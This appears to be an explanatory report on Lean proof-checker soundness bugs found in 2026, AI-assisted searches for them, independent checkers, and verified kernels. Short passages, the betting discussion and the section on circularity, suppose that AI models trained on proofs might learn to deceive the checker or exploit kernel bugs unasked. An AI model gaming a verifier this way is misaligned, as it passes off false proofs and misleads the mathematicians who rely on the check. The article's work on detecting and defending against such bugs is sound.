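The small oversight behind the universe-level bug can matter because Lean restricts what a program may extract from a proof. To enforce this, the kernel must check whether a type is a proposition. The type's universe level may be a complicated expression that simplifies to 0, the level of propositions, for some values of its variables. If the kernel misses this case, it can apply the looser rules for ordinary data.

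OpenAI's search led to six changes. Three fixed definite soundness bugs, one of which reached exported proofs. Of the other three, one addressed a possible soundness bug and two had no known effect on soundness.

### Three more routes to False

Selsam then used OpenAI's internal models to find three more ways to prove False. Lean's developers fixed them in a patch on August 21, and de Moura published a second postmortem three days later. *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), in the Lean Language Reference, describes the fixes in detail.

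The kernel often has to check whether two expressions are definitionally equal, and it stores positive results to save time. The check never reports a false equality, but it can miss a true one. For example, it might confirm that a equals b and that b equals c, yet fail to confirm that a equals c. The kernel grouped expressions it had found equal, so after confirming the first two equalities, it had a and c in the same group and accepted the third equality as well.

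That extra yes was correct, since a and c really are equal, but it made the kernel's answer depend on which comparisons it had made before. Different parts of one check could therefore get different answers. A specially designed input used this to create a recursor whose type did not match its computation rule, and derived False from the mismatch. An OpenAI agent turned the report into two different exploits, and nanoda rejected both. The kernel now stores an answer for each pair of expressions and no longer combines the answers.

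One bug was in how the kernel checks whether an expression is a proposition. The kernel computes the expression's type and checks whether the result is Sort 0. If the computation got stuck before reaching any sort, the kernel treated the expression as not a proposition when it should have rejected it. It then skipped the rule that stops programs from extracting ordinary data from proofs, which made False provable.

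Nanoda also accepted this false proof, but Lean's developers believe that lean4lean would have rejected it. The kernel now requires a sort and raises an error otherwise. The developers had to make the repair twice because another part of the kernel contained a copy of the old, faulty test for propositions, even though a comment above it said to use the shared one.

Lean's runtime keeps a 32-bit count of the references to each object in memory so that it can free the object when nothing uses it. An attacker who created enough references could make the count wrap around, and the runtime could then free memory that the kernel still needed. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could extend this into a proof of False. The runtime now freezes a count that overflows, so it never frees that object. The bug did not affect nanoda or other checkers that don't use Lean's runtime.

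The August patch also closed some gaps before anyone had used them to prove False in Lean. The official Linux releases had included an old version of GMP, the library that handles very large numbers, with bugs that could produce wrong results in rare cases. Lean now requires a newer version. The kernel also no longer computes natural numbers larger than 128 MB unless the user raises the limit.

Another new safeguard makes the kernel type-check the recursors it generates, a check that Adjedj had noticed was missing. It also checks that the result of each computation rule has the type the recursor requires, because a faulty rule can still produce a well-typed expression of the wrong type.

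Version 4.34.0 followed on September 14 with the same fixes. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) explains that the three routes matter to people who check proofs from untrusted sources, because they don't arise from ordinary source code.

In September the security company Trail of Bits found another way to make Lean appear to accept a very short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The error was in a function that cuts pieces out of text, not in the kernel (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026).

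### Time, cost and skill

Lean's developers fixed the bugs much faster than developers of other provers had fixed some earlier ones. Isabelle's users had waited about two years for a fix for circular definitions, and Rocq's developers had taken eight years to deal with the consequences of template polymorphism. In 2026, Gopinathan explained the Collatz bug three days after it became public, and Lean's developers released a new version less than a day later.

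A quick repair doesn't protect people who haven't installed it, as the week-old copy of nanoda showed. Such figures also don't measure how long a bug existed before anyone found it. Nobody had reported the Collatz bug in any of the affected versions of Lean 4.

The searches also seem to have required few resources. Stérin's took about 72 hours of computing time for four checkers, and Gopinathan's took a weekend. Trail of Bits found its bug while trying out GPT-5.6 on a new method of code review. OpenAI's searches are harder to judge because they used internal models and the release notes do not list the resources they required.

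Expert knowledge still mattered. Stérin relied on tips from specialists, and Kumar had been demonstrating soundness bugs since at least 2015. But the AI systems took over much of the tedious work of reading the code, noticing a missing check and building an input that exploits it. The last step used to offer some protection, because turning a suspicious line of code into a proof of False takes much more work than spotting it. OpenAI's agent did this twice for the same bug.

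### Bad kernels or better searching?

So many bugs came to light in 2026 mainly because the searching improved. VulnCheck's record implies that the Collatz bug was already in Lean's kernel in March, when Stérin's search found nothing there. By July, people were searching harder and with newer models, and after the Collatz file they knew which part of the code to suspect.

But the kernel had avoidable weaknesses. Several bugs occurred because the developers had left out a check they had already written for a similar case. For instance, the rule about free variables covered theorems but not opaque declarations, and the front end checked phantom parameters but the kernel did not. Most of the problems came from features that HOL Light's kernel lacks, such as nested types, universe levels and projections.

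It is harder to say whether Lean's kernel is worse than the others, because nobody seems to have published a comparable AI search of Isabelle, HOL Light or Agda. Lean attracted the most attention because AI companies publish their proofs in it, and its developers invited OpenAI's help and documented the results. A prover with no reported bugs in 2026 may have had fewer people looking for them.

No one can tell how many bugs remain in Lean. By late November, version 4.35.0 of the official kernel rejected all 97 invalid proofs in the Lean Kernel Arena collection, which includes tests based on the Collatz bug. The known bugs are therefore unlikely to return, but the collection can only test for mistakes that someone has already thought of.

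In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard says he thinks the Lean code for an AI-written proof provides important evidence, but only after some further tests. He disagrees both with people who concluded from the summer's bugs that a Lean check of such a proof is worth little and with those who still took any such check as final. In November, he noted that nobody had systematically run the further tests on the hundreds of mathematics papers OpenAI had released in October, about 45% of which came with Lean code.

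Max and Thomas have bet $256 on whether the next false proof will be harder to expose. Max wins if, within a year of their post, someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof of a significant result that passes Comparator and takes experienced Lean users at least 48 hours to recognize as flawed. The flaw could be a subtly wrong statement or a soundness bug. Max expects training to reward models for deceiving the checker, and suspects that some of OpenAI's bugs may have turned up that way rather than in a deliberate search.

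Thomas, who reviews metaprograms for the Mathlib Initiative, also expects more soundness bugs and more cheating. He thinks people will probably notice in time, because Lean gives them many ways to inspect a suspicious proof. For the Collatz file, printing the bad declaration as ordinary Lean code and feeding it back in would have exposed the problem, because the front end would have rejected it.

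## Do independent checkers catch what one kernel misses?

In a March 2026 blog post, Leonardo de Moura argued that a false proof would have to fool every independent Lean checker at once, and that some independent checker had caught each of Lean 4's soundness bugs. In July, after the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, Paulson replied that he knew of no case where an independent checker had detected an error that a prover's own kernel had missed. He compared stored proofs to a spare car that you tow everywhere in case of a breakdown, only to find when your car breaks down that the spare doesn't work either.

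The two claims are compatible. De Moura was asking whether a second checker would reject a bad proof if someone ran it, while Paulson was asking whether a second checker had ever been the first to reveal a bug. Suppose someone finds a kernel bug by reading the code, builds a false proof from it, and then sees nanoda reject that proof. This supports de Moura, since anyone who runs both checkers is safe from that proof. Paulson's claim also holds, because the bug was already known before nanoda rejected the proof.

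### Who found the bugs of 2026, and who rejected them

The table applies both questions to the eight soundness bugs that Lean's developers fixed in summer 2026. Its sources are de Moura's first postmortem and the release notes in the Lean Language Reference.

| Bug | Found by | Other checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Free variables in opaque declarations | Hulin with GPT-5.6 Sol | No result reported |
| Unchecked phantom parameters (the Collatz file) | Kumar with an AI model | lean4lean had the same bug; an old nanoda accepted the file |
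| Universe levels of possible propositions | OpenAI | nanoda rejected it |
| Module system | OpenAI | nanoda rejected it |
| Name clashes in nested types | OpenAI | nanoda rejected it |
| Equality answers that depended on earlier comparisons | OpenAI | nanoda rejected both exploits |
| Stuck test for propositions | OpenAI | nanoda accepted it; lean4lean would probably reject it |
| Overflowing reference count | OpenAI | nanoda was unaffected |

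Paulson's claim holds in all eight cases. People found the bugs by using AI to search for them, not by noticing that two checkers disagreed about a proof.

De Moura's claim also holds, but only narrowly. Nanoda wrongly accepted the proof in the stuck test, and Lean's developers only believe that lean4lean would have rejected it. Lean4lean also had the Collatz bug, and nanoda's developers had fixed an unrelated bug in nanoda only days before Kumar published his file.

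Only some rows are evidence for writing a second checker. An attacker can exploit three of the bugs (opaque declarations, the module system and name clashes) only with code that runs in the same process as the kernel. Exporting the proof and rechecking it in a fresh process would stop these attacks, even with the official kernel. A differently written checker clearly helped with the universe-level bug, because that bug survives export, and it probably helped with the equality and reference-count bugs. Nanoda also lacked an earlier bug in the official kernel's arithmetic.

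Two older cases come close to refuting Paulson. In 2014, Enrico Tassi used coqchk to find missing universe constraints, but Rocq's own developers wrote coqchk, and the error was in the saved files. Carneiro reports that the lean4lean project led to the discovery and repair of one soundness bug. But he credits the work of verifying the kernel, which is different from running a second checker on a proof and getting a different answer.

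Honest proofs seldom trigger a soundness bug, so two checkers will agree on nearly all of them, which explains why such cases are rare. Paulson's observation comes mostly from decades of honest use, so it is weak evidence of how often a second checker would stop someone who was trying to cheat.

In slides from June 2026, Lean (2026) goes further than de Moura and claims that disagreement between kernels "exposes bugs that neither would catch alone". The best evidence for this concerns bugs in the newer checkers. By February, Joachim Breitner's tests for comparing checkers had helped uncover problems in both nanoda and lean4lean.

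In the second half of his car analogy, Paulson says that towing the spare made the car break down. He means that only logics that store proofs seem to need so much in the kernel. But storing proofs alone doesn't require a large kernel, since HOL Light's optional extension can record them too.

### Random errors and deliberate attacks

A proof is bad if its conclusion does not follow. If you trust a proof only when two checkers accept it, the bad proofs that get through are those that both accept. Requiring a third checker to accept each proof too can exclude more bad proofs but cannot let new ones through.

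Suppose that bad proofs come from honest mistakes and that each checker accepts one in 10,000 of them. If the checkers fail independently, both will accept only one in 100 million. If the second checker accepts half of the bad proofs that the first accepts, both will accept one in 20,000, which is still half the risk of using one checker.

An attacker doesn't pick bad proofs at random. They need just one member of A₁ ∩ A₂, however rare such proofs are.

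Even if each checker has a bug, there may be no false proof that both accept. If an attacker puts a trick for each checker side by side in one file, each checker rejects the trick meant for the other. The attacker needs a file in which every part gets past both. The Collatz file got past both because the trick for nanoda was inside the argument that the official kernel never checked. A bug that makes a checker skip part of a proof is therefore especially useful to an attacker.

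If checkers err randomly and independently, the probability that all of them miss an error is the product of their individual probabilities. An attacker who can combine bugs in this way has to find one bug in each checker and then fit them together, so the total work is closer to the sum of the work for each checker. Tristan Stérin's AI search in March had already found proofs of False in both nanoda and lean4lean, though none in the official kernel.

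Requiring two checkers to agree also has a drawback, because users lose every valid proof that either one fails to accept. On a standard set of 150 valid tests, lean4lean wrongly rejects seven, according to the Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"*. One of these is a 1.5 GB file called navier-stokes-euler, which the official kernel and nanoda both accept.

### Why separately written programs fail together

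Software engineers faced this problem long before Lean existed. In N-version programming, first proposed in 1978, several teams write a program from the same specification, and the system follows the majority. With three versions, two correct ones outvote a faulty one, as The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) explains. (A majority vote would be too lenient for proof checkers, since a bad proof would need to fool only two of the three.)

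The method works best if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification, and the researchers ran each version on a million tests. The individual versions were extremely reliable, but multiple versions failed on the same test substantially more often than independence would predict.

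Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson point out that they had examined only one aspect of the method, the statistical independence of failures.

Programs can fail together even if their programmers never talk to each other, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose every version handles the same 99% of inputs correctly, and each has a 10% chance of failing on any input in the other 1%. Each version then fails on 0.1% of all inputs. Two versions fail together on 1% × 10% × 10% of inputs, or one in 10,000. That is 100 times the rate of one in a million that we would expect if their failures were independent.

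Lean checkers seem to have difficulty with inputs such as nested types, universe levels and recursors. Of the 36 checkers the Lean Kernel Arena was testing in late November, six accepted the same invalid proof, whose name refers to recursor rules in nested types. Two of the six, metalean-slow and metalean-fast, are variants of one program.

Shared code is an even more direct cause. Lean4lean had the Collatz bug because Carneiro ported its treatment of inductive types from the official kernel. Its page on the Lean Kernel Arena describes it as "not really an independent implementation". Carneiro chose to write it in Lean partly for practical reasons, but he concedes that there are reasons not to use Lean for a truly independent checker. Other Arena entries are forks of nanoda or translations of one program into several languages. *Checker "kiota"* explicitly states that the program was written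 from scratch and is not a nanoda fork.

Checkers also lack a full specification to work from. In January 2026, Breitner's tests showed that nanoda accepted "theorems" whose statements were not propositions. Nobody could use this to prove False, but the official kernel rejected such declarations. In the Lean Kernel Arena discussion, Breitner said that checkers should probably agree on such points, because there was "not much more to rely on for a specification than the official kernel". Chris Bailey added the check to nanoda the same day. Such changes make the checkers more compatible, but a checker that copies an unsound rule from the official kernel will be unsound too.

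All of the Arena's checkers also read the same export format. Lean's *Comparator*, the tool for judging untrusted proofs, needs the official exporter, lean4export, even if the user adds nanoda. An error in the exporter therefore reaches every checker.

The export file also contains some information that checkers should generate themselves, such as the computation rules for recursors. Nanoda once compared the file's rules with themselves instead of with rules it had generated, so an attacker could supply a false rule for the natural numbers and derive False. Kiota generates these rules itself instead of relying on the file.

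### What the Lean Kernel Arena tests

Breitner launched the Lean Kernel Arena in January 2026. It had five checkers in late February, seven in March and 36 by late November. The first five were the official kernel, lean4lean, nanoda, an unfinished checker in Python, and Breitner's own "mini" kernel, a naive implementation that supports only part of Lean. He promised a drink to anyone who found a hole in the mini kernel, because every hole would point to a missing test.

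Each test is an exported file. A checker should accept the valid proofs and reject the invalid ones. It may also decline a test, for example because it doesn't support some feature, and the Arena counts crashes and timeouts as declining. The Arena ranks checkers first by how many proofs they wrongly accept, then by how many they wrongly reject, and then by how long they take to check Mathlib.

The collection has grown along with the number of checkers. A June snapshot, the Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"*, has 49 invalid and 102 valid proofs. By late November there were 97 invalid and 150 valid ones. The results for the invalid proofs were:

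| Result on the 97 invalid proofs | Checkers |
|---|---|
| Rejected all of them | 15 |
| Accepted none but declined some | 12 |
| Accepted at least one | 9 |

One of the nine is written in Vow, a new programming language intended for AI agents. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes it as "sound-by-construction on what it accepts", but the checker accepts two of the invalid proofs.

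A checker needs both kinds of test. The Lean Kernel Arena has also run a dummy program, *always-decline*, which never accepts a false proof but is useless because it declines everything.

A checker can also reject an invalid proof for the wrong reason. In the June snapshot, sonanoda, an experimental fork of nanoda, was credited with rejecting all the invalid proofs. One of these is meant to catch checkers that misjudge whether a universe level can be zero. Sonanoda rejected it because the file lacked a "lean" field that the program expected near the start, so it never reached the faulty proof. This still counted as a correct rejection. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"* notes that the Arena can't tell nanoda's rejections of proofs from its other failures, so nanoda's results need similar caution.

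Another 30 tests have no expected outcome because they cover corner cases where the Arena accepts either answer. Some of the best checkers disagree about them. For instance, the official kernel rejects a test called eta-ctor, while nano-lean, the fastest checker, accepts it. So when two checkers disagree, someone still has to work out whether either is unsound.

A perfect score is good evidence that a checker handles Lean's ordinary features and avoids the known bugs, but weaker evidence that it avoids unknown ones. Carneiro observes that soundness bugs tend to occur where developers wrote too few tests because they hadn't thought of the possible error. The Arena collects mistakes from many developers, so someone writing a new checker can test for errors that others made.

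### Checking very large libraries

A second checker is useful only if it can finish. Mathlib has over 2.2 million lines of Lean code, according to de Moura's *Lean*, but its export file has 112.1 million lines, about 50 for every line that people wrote. The June version of the file had 100 million.

Nanoda checks the current file in 16 minutes of computing time, about half the official kernel's time, while lean4lean takes 40 minutes. Bailey explains that nanoda can use simpler data structures because it only has to check proofs. Deeply nested proofs can still cause trouble. The Arena raises one of nanoda's memory limits from 16 to 256 MB because some tests exceed the default.

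Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he found with Claude, has about 17 million lines of Lean code by Rubinstein's count, nearly eight times as many as Mathlib. If its export file grew in proportion, it would have almost 900 million lines, and at the same speed the official kernel would need more than four hours and about 75 GB of memory to check it. These estimates are rough, because AI-written code may expand differently and users can export just the parts a theorem depends on. *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, by de Moura, predicts that AI will make the scaling problem larger because it produces more proof attempts and code.

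Four hours is an acceptable wait for an important theorem, and the fastest checkers on the Arena are over 20 times faster than the official kernel. But some techniques that save time can also introduce errors. Sonanoda skips certain type comparisons between proofs, which is safe only if the surrounding expressions are already known to be well typed. The official kernel's equality bug came from storing earlier answers to avoid repeating work.

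Breitner's mini kernel avoids most such complications. It accepts none of the 97 invalid proofs, though it declines 21 of them. It also declines Mathlib, so users who want a second check of a large library need a more complicated checker.

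## Can a proof checker itself be proved correct?

A verified checker comes with a machine-checked proof about its correctness. Unlike tests, that proof covers every possible input. Researchers have built such checkers for HOL, Isabelle, Rocq and Lean, but each proof either relies on an unproved assumption or leaves part of the question open.

### What Gödel's theorem rules out

Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, also from 1931, states that a consistent system of rules that covers basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. The argument uses a statement G that means "G has no proof in this system":

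1. Suppose the system proves G. It can then check that proof, so it also proves that G has a proof. This is the negation of G, so the system is inconsistent.
2. Therefore, if the system is consistent, G has no proof, and G is true.
3. Steps 1 and 2 need only basic arithmetic, so the system can prove "if this system is consistent, then G".
4. If the system also proved its own consistency, it would prove G. By step 1, it would then be inconsistent.

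Gödel's second incompleteness theorem applies to HOL Light, Rocq and Lean. To prove that one of their kernels never accepts a proof of False, you have to assume something the kernel's logic cannot prove, or settle for a weaker result. A prover's proof of its own consistency would not be reassuring anyway, because an inconsistent prover can prove every statement, including its own consistency.

"The checker is correct" combines three separate claims:

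- The logic has a model. A model interprets every expression as a mathematical object, usually a set, so that the axioms are true and the rules lead only from true statements to true ones. False is not true in any model, so the logic cannot prove it.
- The algorithm implements the logic. Whatever the checker accepts has a proof by the logic's rules.
- The machine code implements the algorithm. The compiler and the runtime have not introduced errors.

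Gödel's theorem directly limits only proofs that the logic has a model. You can prove that a program follows a list of rules without proving that the rules are consistent.

### From HOL Light to Candle

In 2006, Harrison used HOL Light to prove that HOL Light's own inference rules are sound. He dealt with Gödel's theorem by proving two versions of the result.

One version leaves out the axiom of infinity. Every type can then be finite, because there are only nᵐ functions from a type with m elements to a type with n elements. A single infinite set can contain all these finite types, and the full logic of HOL Light can provide such a set.

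The other version covers the full logic but needs an extra axiom. The axiom of infinity makes the basic type ind infinite. The type of functions from ind to the truth values is larger, and repeating this step gives an endless sequence of ever larger types. A model has to contain all of them, and HOL Light cannot prove that any type is large enough to hold them. Harrison therefore added an axiom that such a type exists.

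Even the weaker version is useful, because most implementation bugs in HOL kernels had involved renaming variables, and the code for renaming is the same with or without an axiom of infinity. But Harrison verified a detailed description of the kernel instead of the OCaml program itself. He also left out the rules for definitions, where the original HOL system had its soundness flaw.

Ramana Kumar and colleagues filled both gaps. As Nipkow and Roßkopf summarize, they formalized HOL with its definition rules, proved it sound and produced a verified kernel down to the level of machine language. They worked in HOL4 and assumed a universe of sets whose existence cannot be proved in HOL4. They produced the machine code with CakeML, a dialect of ML whose compiler has been proved to preserve the behavior of the source program.

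This work led to Candle, the prover Kumar was promoting when he published the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. Candle is a version of HOL Light written in CakeML. Users also write their tactics in CakeML, so the correctness proof has to cover any program they might run. The proof guarantees that every theorem Candle prints follows from its axioms, whatever that program does. HOL Light can't guarantee this because its users have access to OCaml's unsafe cast, which CakeML lacks. Candle's users still have to trust the processor and HOL4, which checked the correctness proof.

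### Checkers for Rocq and Isabelle

In the MetaCoq project, Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues wrote a type checker for Coq in Coq and proved that it follows a formal specification of Coq's rules. Nipkow and Roßkopf describe it as the first verified implementation of a checker for Coq's kernel.

Gödel's theorem limits even the verification of the algorithm. The checker compares expressions by evaluating them, and Coq accepts a program only if it always finishes, so Sozeau's team needed to know that evaluating a well-typed expression always ends. Coq cannot prove this, because it would imply that Coq is consistent. Evaluating an axiom-free proof of False would have to end in one of False's constructors, and False has none. The team therefore assumed that evaluation always ends.

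"Coq Coq Correct!" (2020) presented a checker that left out modules and template polymorphism and assumed that the guard checker was correct. All three had been sources of critical bugs in Rocq.

Isabelle's kernel would be hard to verify because it uses multithreading and other techniques for speed, so Nipkow and Roßkopf instead verified a separate checker for the proof terms that Isabelle can optionally store. If their checker accepts a proof, the theorem is provable in Isabelle's metalogic, the small general logic in which Isabelle/HOL and other systems state their axioms.

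"Isabelle's Metalogic: Formalization and Proof Checker" does not try to prove that the metalogic has a model, so it needs no stronger logic. It does need an exact definition of the metalogic. Earlier published descriptions left out type classes, which restrict the types a type variable can stand for, so the paper gives the first complete formalization.

An error in code that translates between Isabelle and the checker could undermine the result. To keep this unverified code short, Nipkow and Roßkopf copied many of Isabelle's own data structures. For example, Isabelle stores bound variables as numbers, a method that de Bruijn invented. Each number counts how many other functions lie between the variable and the function that introduces it:

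```
λx. λy. x    becomes    λ. λ. 1
λx. λy. y    becomes    λ. λ. 0
```

Expressions that differ only in the names of their bound variables become identical, so the checker does not have to rename variables. Nipkow and Roßkopf concede that the checker is inefficient. By 2021 it could handle only moderately sized theories.

### The unfinished verification of lean4lean

Before writing lean4lean, Mario Carneiro constructed a set-theoretic model of Lean's logic on paper. The model needs another inaccessible cardinal for each of Lean's universe levels. These cardinals are infinite sizes so large that the sets below them form a self-contained universe. Lean can prove the consistency of a version of itself with any fixed number of levels, but not of the full logic, which has infinitely many. Harrison's situation in HOL Light was similar.

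Carneiro wanted lean4lean to come with a complete proof of its correctness, written in Lean. By 2024 he had formally defined Lean's typing rules, proved some theorems about them, and stated others without proof. He had also verified a few representative functions of the checker. The program could already check all of Mathlib, but it ran 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel.

Much of the missing work concerned general facts about the typing rules. One seemingly obvious example is that if the function types A → B and C → D are definitionally equal, then A must equal C and B must equal D. This is difficult to prove for a logic with as many kinds of equality as Lean's.

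In October 2026 de Moura expected the verification to be complete within a few months. On December 3 Breitner mentioned rumours that AI had finished the theory, though nobody had published the result. De Moura considers the project important because lean4lean follows the official C++ kernel very closely. If part of lean4lean's algorithm were impossible to verify, Lean's developers would know which part of their own kernel to inspect.

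### A checker that justified every step

Breitner did not want to wait for lean4lean. On July 30, five days after the Collatz file appeared, he asked Claude to build a checker that would use set theory to justify every step it took. He calls this a verifying checker, as opposed to a verified one. Its justifications would show that a particular proof was correct, but not that the checker would handle the next proof correctly.

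The program was a fork of nanoda with a small LCF-style prover for set theory inside it. For each Lean expression e, the checker constructed a set [e] that represented its meaning. It then had to prove a statement about these sets at each step:

| Step of the checker | Statement to prove in set theory |
|---|---|
| e evaluates to e′, or e and e′ are definitionally equal | [e] = [e′] |
| e has type t | [e] ∈ [t] |

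After a few weeks, the program could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but Breitner concluded that it would never be fast enough. Constructing and storing all the statements about sets took a lot of extra work.

The other problem arose even in simple evaluations. Take a function that adds 1 to a natural number, and apply it to 2:

(λn. n + 1) 2 = 2 + 1

This equation holds in set theory if [λn. n + 1] is a function and [2] is in its domain. The checker might already have proved that the whole left side belongs to the set of natural numbers, but that alone doesn't establish these facts about its two parts. An ordinary type checker can rely on the typing rules, under which such an expression has a type only if its parts have compatible types. Breitner's checker couldn't rely on such a theory, so it had to compute the types of the parts again before evaluating the expression, extra work that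 he calls a "certification tax".

He abandoned the program without announcing it and later published the code as an archive. His tool for constructing inductive types from simpler ones grew out of it.

### Con-leche

Breitner's next checker, con-leche, avoids this drawback because its proof covers all inputs in advance. Anthropic's models Claude Fable and Claude Opus wrote the program and the correctness proof under his supervision. De Moura calls con-leche the first Lean kernel that is written in Lean and comes with a proof of consistency.

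The theorem is that every environment (table of declarations) that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. The proof follows Carneiro's model and assumes that the set theory is consistent.

It follows that con-leche never accepts a proof of False:

1. Suppose con-leche accepted an environment that contained a proof p of False.
2. By the theorem, the environment has a model, in which p is an element of the set that represents False.
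3. False has no proofs, so that set is empty. An empty set has no elements, so con-leche cannot have accepted p.

The same theorem rules out bugs like the one behind the Collatz file, where Lean's official kernel accepted a nested type without checking one of its arguments. If con-leche had made this mistake, Claude would have had to prove that such a type always has a model, even if the unchecked argument is meaningless. No such proof exists, and the attempt would have exposed the missing check.

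Con-leche is also fast. In October it used 69% as many processor instructions as the official kernel to check Mathlib, and it finished in about 100 seconds on eight threads. By late November it used half as many instructions, according to the Lean Kernel Arena.

The consistency theorem does not guarantee that con-leche accepts valid proofs, so con-leche still needs ordinary tests. It gives no wrong verdicts on the Arena, but it gives no verdict on 3 of the 97 invalid proofs and 6 of the 150 valid ones, including an 863 MB file called cedar.

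### Con-ron

Con-leche's proof is about its algorithm, but the running program also depends on Lean's compiler, which translates it into machine code, and on Lean's runtime and large-number library. This dependence is a real risk, since in August 2026 Lean's developers had to fix a runtime bug that could lead to a proof of False.

Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and called the result con-ron. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that con-ron refines con-leche's algorithm. This means that con-leche's algorithm would accept any environment that con-ron accepts, so the consistency theorem applies to those environments.

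Con-ron still depends on the Rust compiler and runtime, but de Moura thinks it very unlikely that these contain the same bug as Lean's, so he recommends using both checkers. The argument for independence is stronger here than for most pairs of Lean checkers, because the proofs already deal with errors in the shared algorithm and only the compilers and runtimes have to fail independently. Con-ron also checks Mathlib in about 56% of the computing time con-leche needs.

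The projects cover different parts of the route from logic to machine code:

| Project | Does the logic have a model? | Does the algorithm implement it? | Does the proof reach machine code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrison's HOL Light proof | Yes, without infinity or with an extra axiom | Yes, but without definitions | No |
| Candle | Yes, assuming a universe of sets | Yes | Yes |
| MetaCoq (2020) | No; assumes that evaluation ends | Yes, for most of Coq's logic | No |
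| Isabelle proof-term checker | No | Yes | No |
| Lean4lean | Unfinished | Partly | No |
| Con-leche | Yes, assuming set theory | Yes | No |
| Con-ron | Yes, through con-leche | Yes | No, only to the Rust program |

### Checking the Riemann proof

Con-leche was soon used to check a prominent proof. On November 20, five weeks after de Moura announced that Lean shipped with con-leche, Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to run the checks. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists the results available by 22:05 UTC that day.

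The code compiled without errors. The five main theorems include the Riemann hypothesis and its generalization to a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. All five theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The exported proof is 61.6 GB, about ten times the size of Mathlib's export file.

| Checker | Result by the evening of November 20 |
|---|---|
| leanchecker, which reruns the official kernel | Accepted all 175,187 compiled modules |
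| lean4lean | Accepted all 175,187 compiled modules |
| nanoda | Accepted the export in 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| con-leche, latest development version | Accepted the export in 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| con-leche and con-ron, as shipped with Lean 4.36.0 | Declined the export |
| Official kernel on the export | Still running |

Lean4lean at first failed to check five modules because their calculations exceeded its default step limit. It accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit.

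The two programs that shipped with Lean 4.36.0 declined the proof because they did not support one of its inductive types, not because they had found an error. The type was reflexive, meaning that one of its constructors takes a function that returns elements of the type being defined. The newer con-leche supported it and accepted 1,468,418 declarations in its verified mode. By the next day, con-ron and the official kernel had also checked the export, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities. The con-ron used was presumably a newer version too.

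Con-leche's speed made it easier for others to repeat the check. Sutherland estimates that someone with about 50 GB of memory can build con-leche in two minutes. The check then takes less than four minutes on 64 threads.

### Is the argument circular?

The official Lean kernel checked con-leche's correctness proof. If that kernel is unsound, it could have accepted a false proof that con-leche is sound, so one can reasonably ask how much assurance con-leche's approval of a proof adds to the official kernel's.

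Suppose that Lean's logic is sound and that only the kernel's code contains a bug. Leaving compilers and hardware aside, con-leche could then have accepted a false proof of the Riemann hypothesis only if all of the following were true:

- Con-leche has a soundness bug, so its consistency theorem is false.
- The supposed proof of that theorem triggers a bug in the official kernel.
- Alpöge's code triggers the bug in con-leche.

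Alpöge's code would also have had to get past the official kernel, nanoda, and lean4lean. The soundness bugs of summer 2026 all required specially constructed inputs, so both proofs are very unlikely to have triggered suitable bugs by accident.

Claude wrote con-leche's proof and also found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Like any search program, it could have exploited a kernel bug without anyone asking it to, so accidents are not the only concern. Breitner's supervision makes this less likely, and con-leche's developers have published an outline of the proof. A reviewer can compare the formal proof with the outline and look for steps that don't belong.

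A flaw in Lean's logic would be more serious, because an inconsistent logic can prove anything, including that con-leche is sound. The Lean and Mathlib communities write that the proofs of con-leche and con-ron address concerns about the logic. But for anyone who has such concerns, Lean's acceptance of those proofs is not reliable evidence. The mathematical argument, which explains Lean's rules in terms of ordinary sets, is better evidence because logicians can assess it without running Lean.

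The easiest way to strengthen the case further is to run other checkers on con-leche's proof. The Lean Kernel Arena has a 669 MB test called con-leche, which nanoda and con-leche itself accept, as does lean4lean according to its Arena page. If the test contains the correctness proof, as its name suggests, then a bug that exists only in the official kernel cannot explain why the proof passed.

Someone could also redo the consistency proof in a prover with a different logic, such as Isabelle or Candle. They would have to add an axiom about large sets, as Harrison did, but a contradiction in Lean's logic could no longer help the proof succeed. With Candle, the program that checked the proof would itself be verified down to its machine code.

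Con-leche's own machine code would still lack such a guarantee. De Moura wants to verify parts of Lean's compiler, and con-leche would then depend on less unverified software.

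## What else must be trusted, and how is an untrusted proof checked in practice?

A kernel checks whether the declarations it receives follow from the rules and axioms. It cannot check whether an axiom is true, whether Lean ever sent it a given theorem, or whether another program has tampered with its memory. Several false proofs in Lean relied on gaps like these rather than on a mistake in the kernel's logic.

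### Axioms and placeholders

The easiest way to "prove" a theorem is to add an axiom that restates it. The placeholder "sorry" works similarly, because Lean treats it as an axiom that proves everything.

Users guard against this with the command `#print axioms`, which lists the axioms a theorem depends on. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs at most three: propositional extensionality, the axiom of choice, and an axiom about quotients, which are types that treat equivalent elements as equal. Any other axiom on the list needs an explanation.

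But the command itself may be wrong. Rute points out in *A better Lean checker* (2025) that it belongs to Lean's user interface, where people expect more bugs than in the kernel. Niels Voss, another Lean user, added that a malicious file can change what the command prints.

A theorem can also fail to reach the kernel. Shortly before Rute's post, an AI prover from DeepSeek hit a bug in which a common search tactic led Lean to skip a theorem and never add it to the table of accepted declarations. Rerunning the kernel on the finished file would not have exposed this, because the file contained no bad proof for the kernel to reject.

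None of these failures is a kernel bug. The remedy is a separate program that looks up the theorem by name in the finished proof and independently determines which axioms the theorem depends on.

### Compiled evaluation

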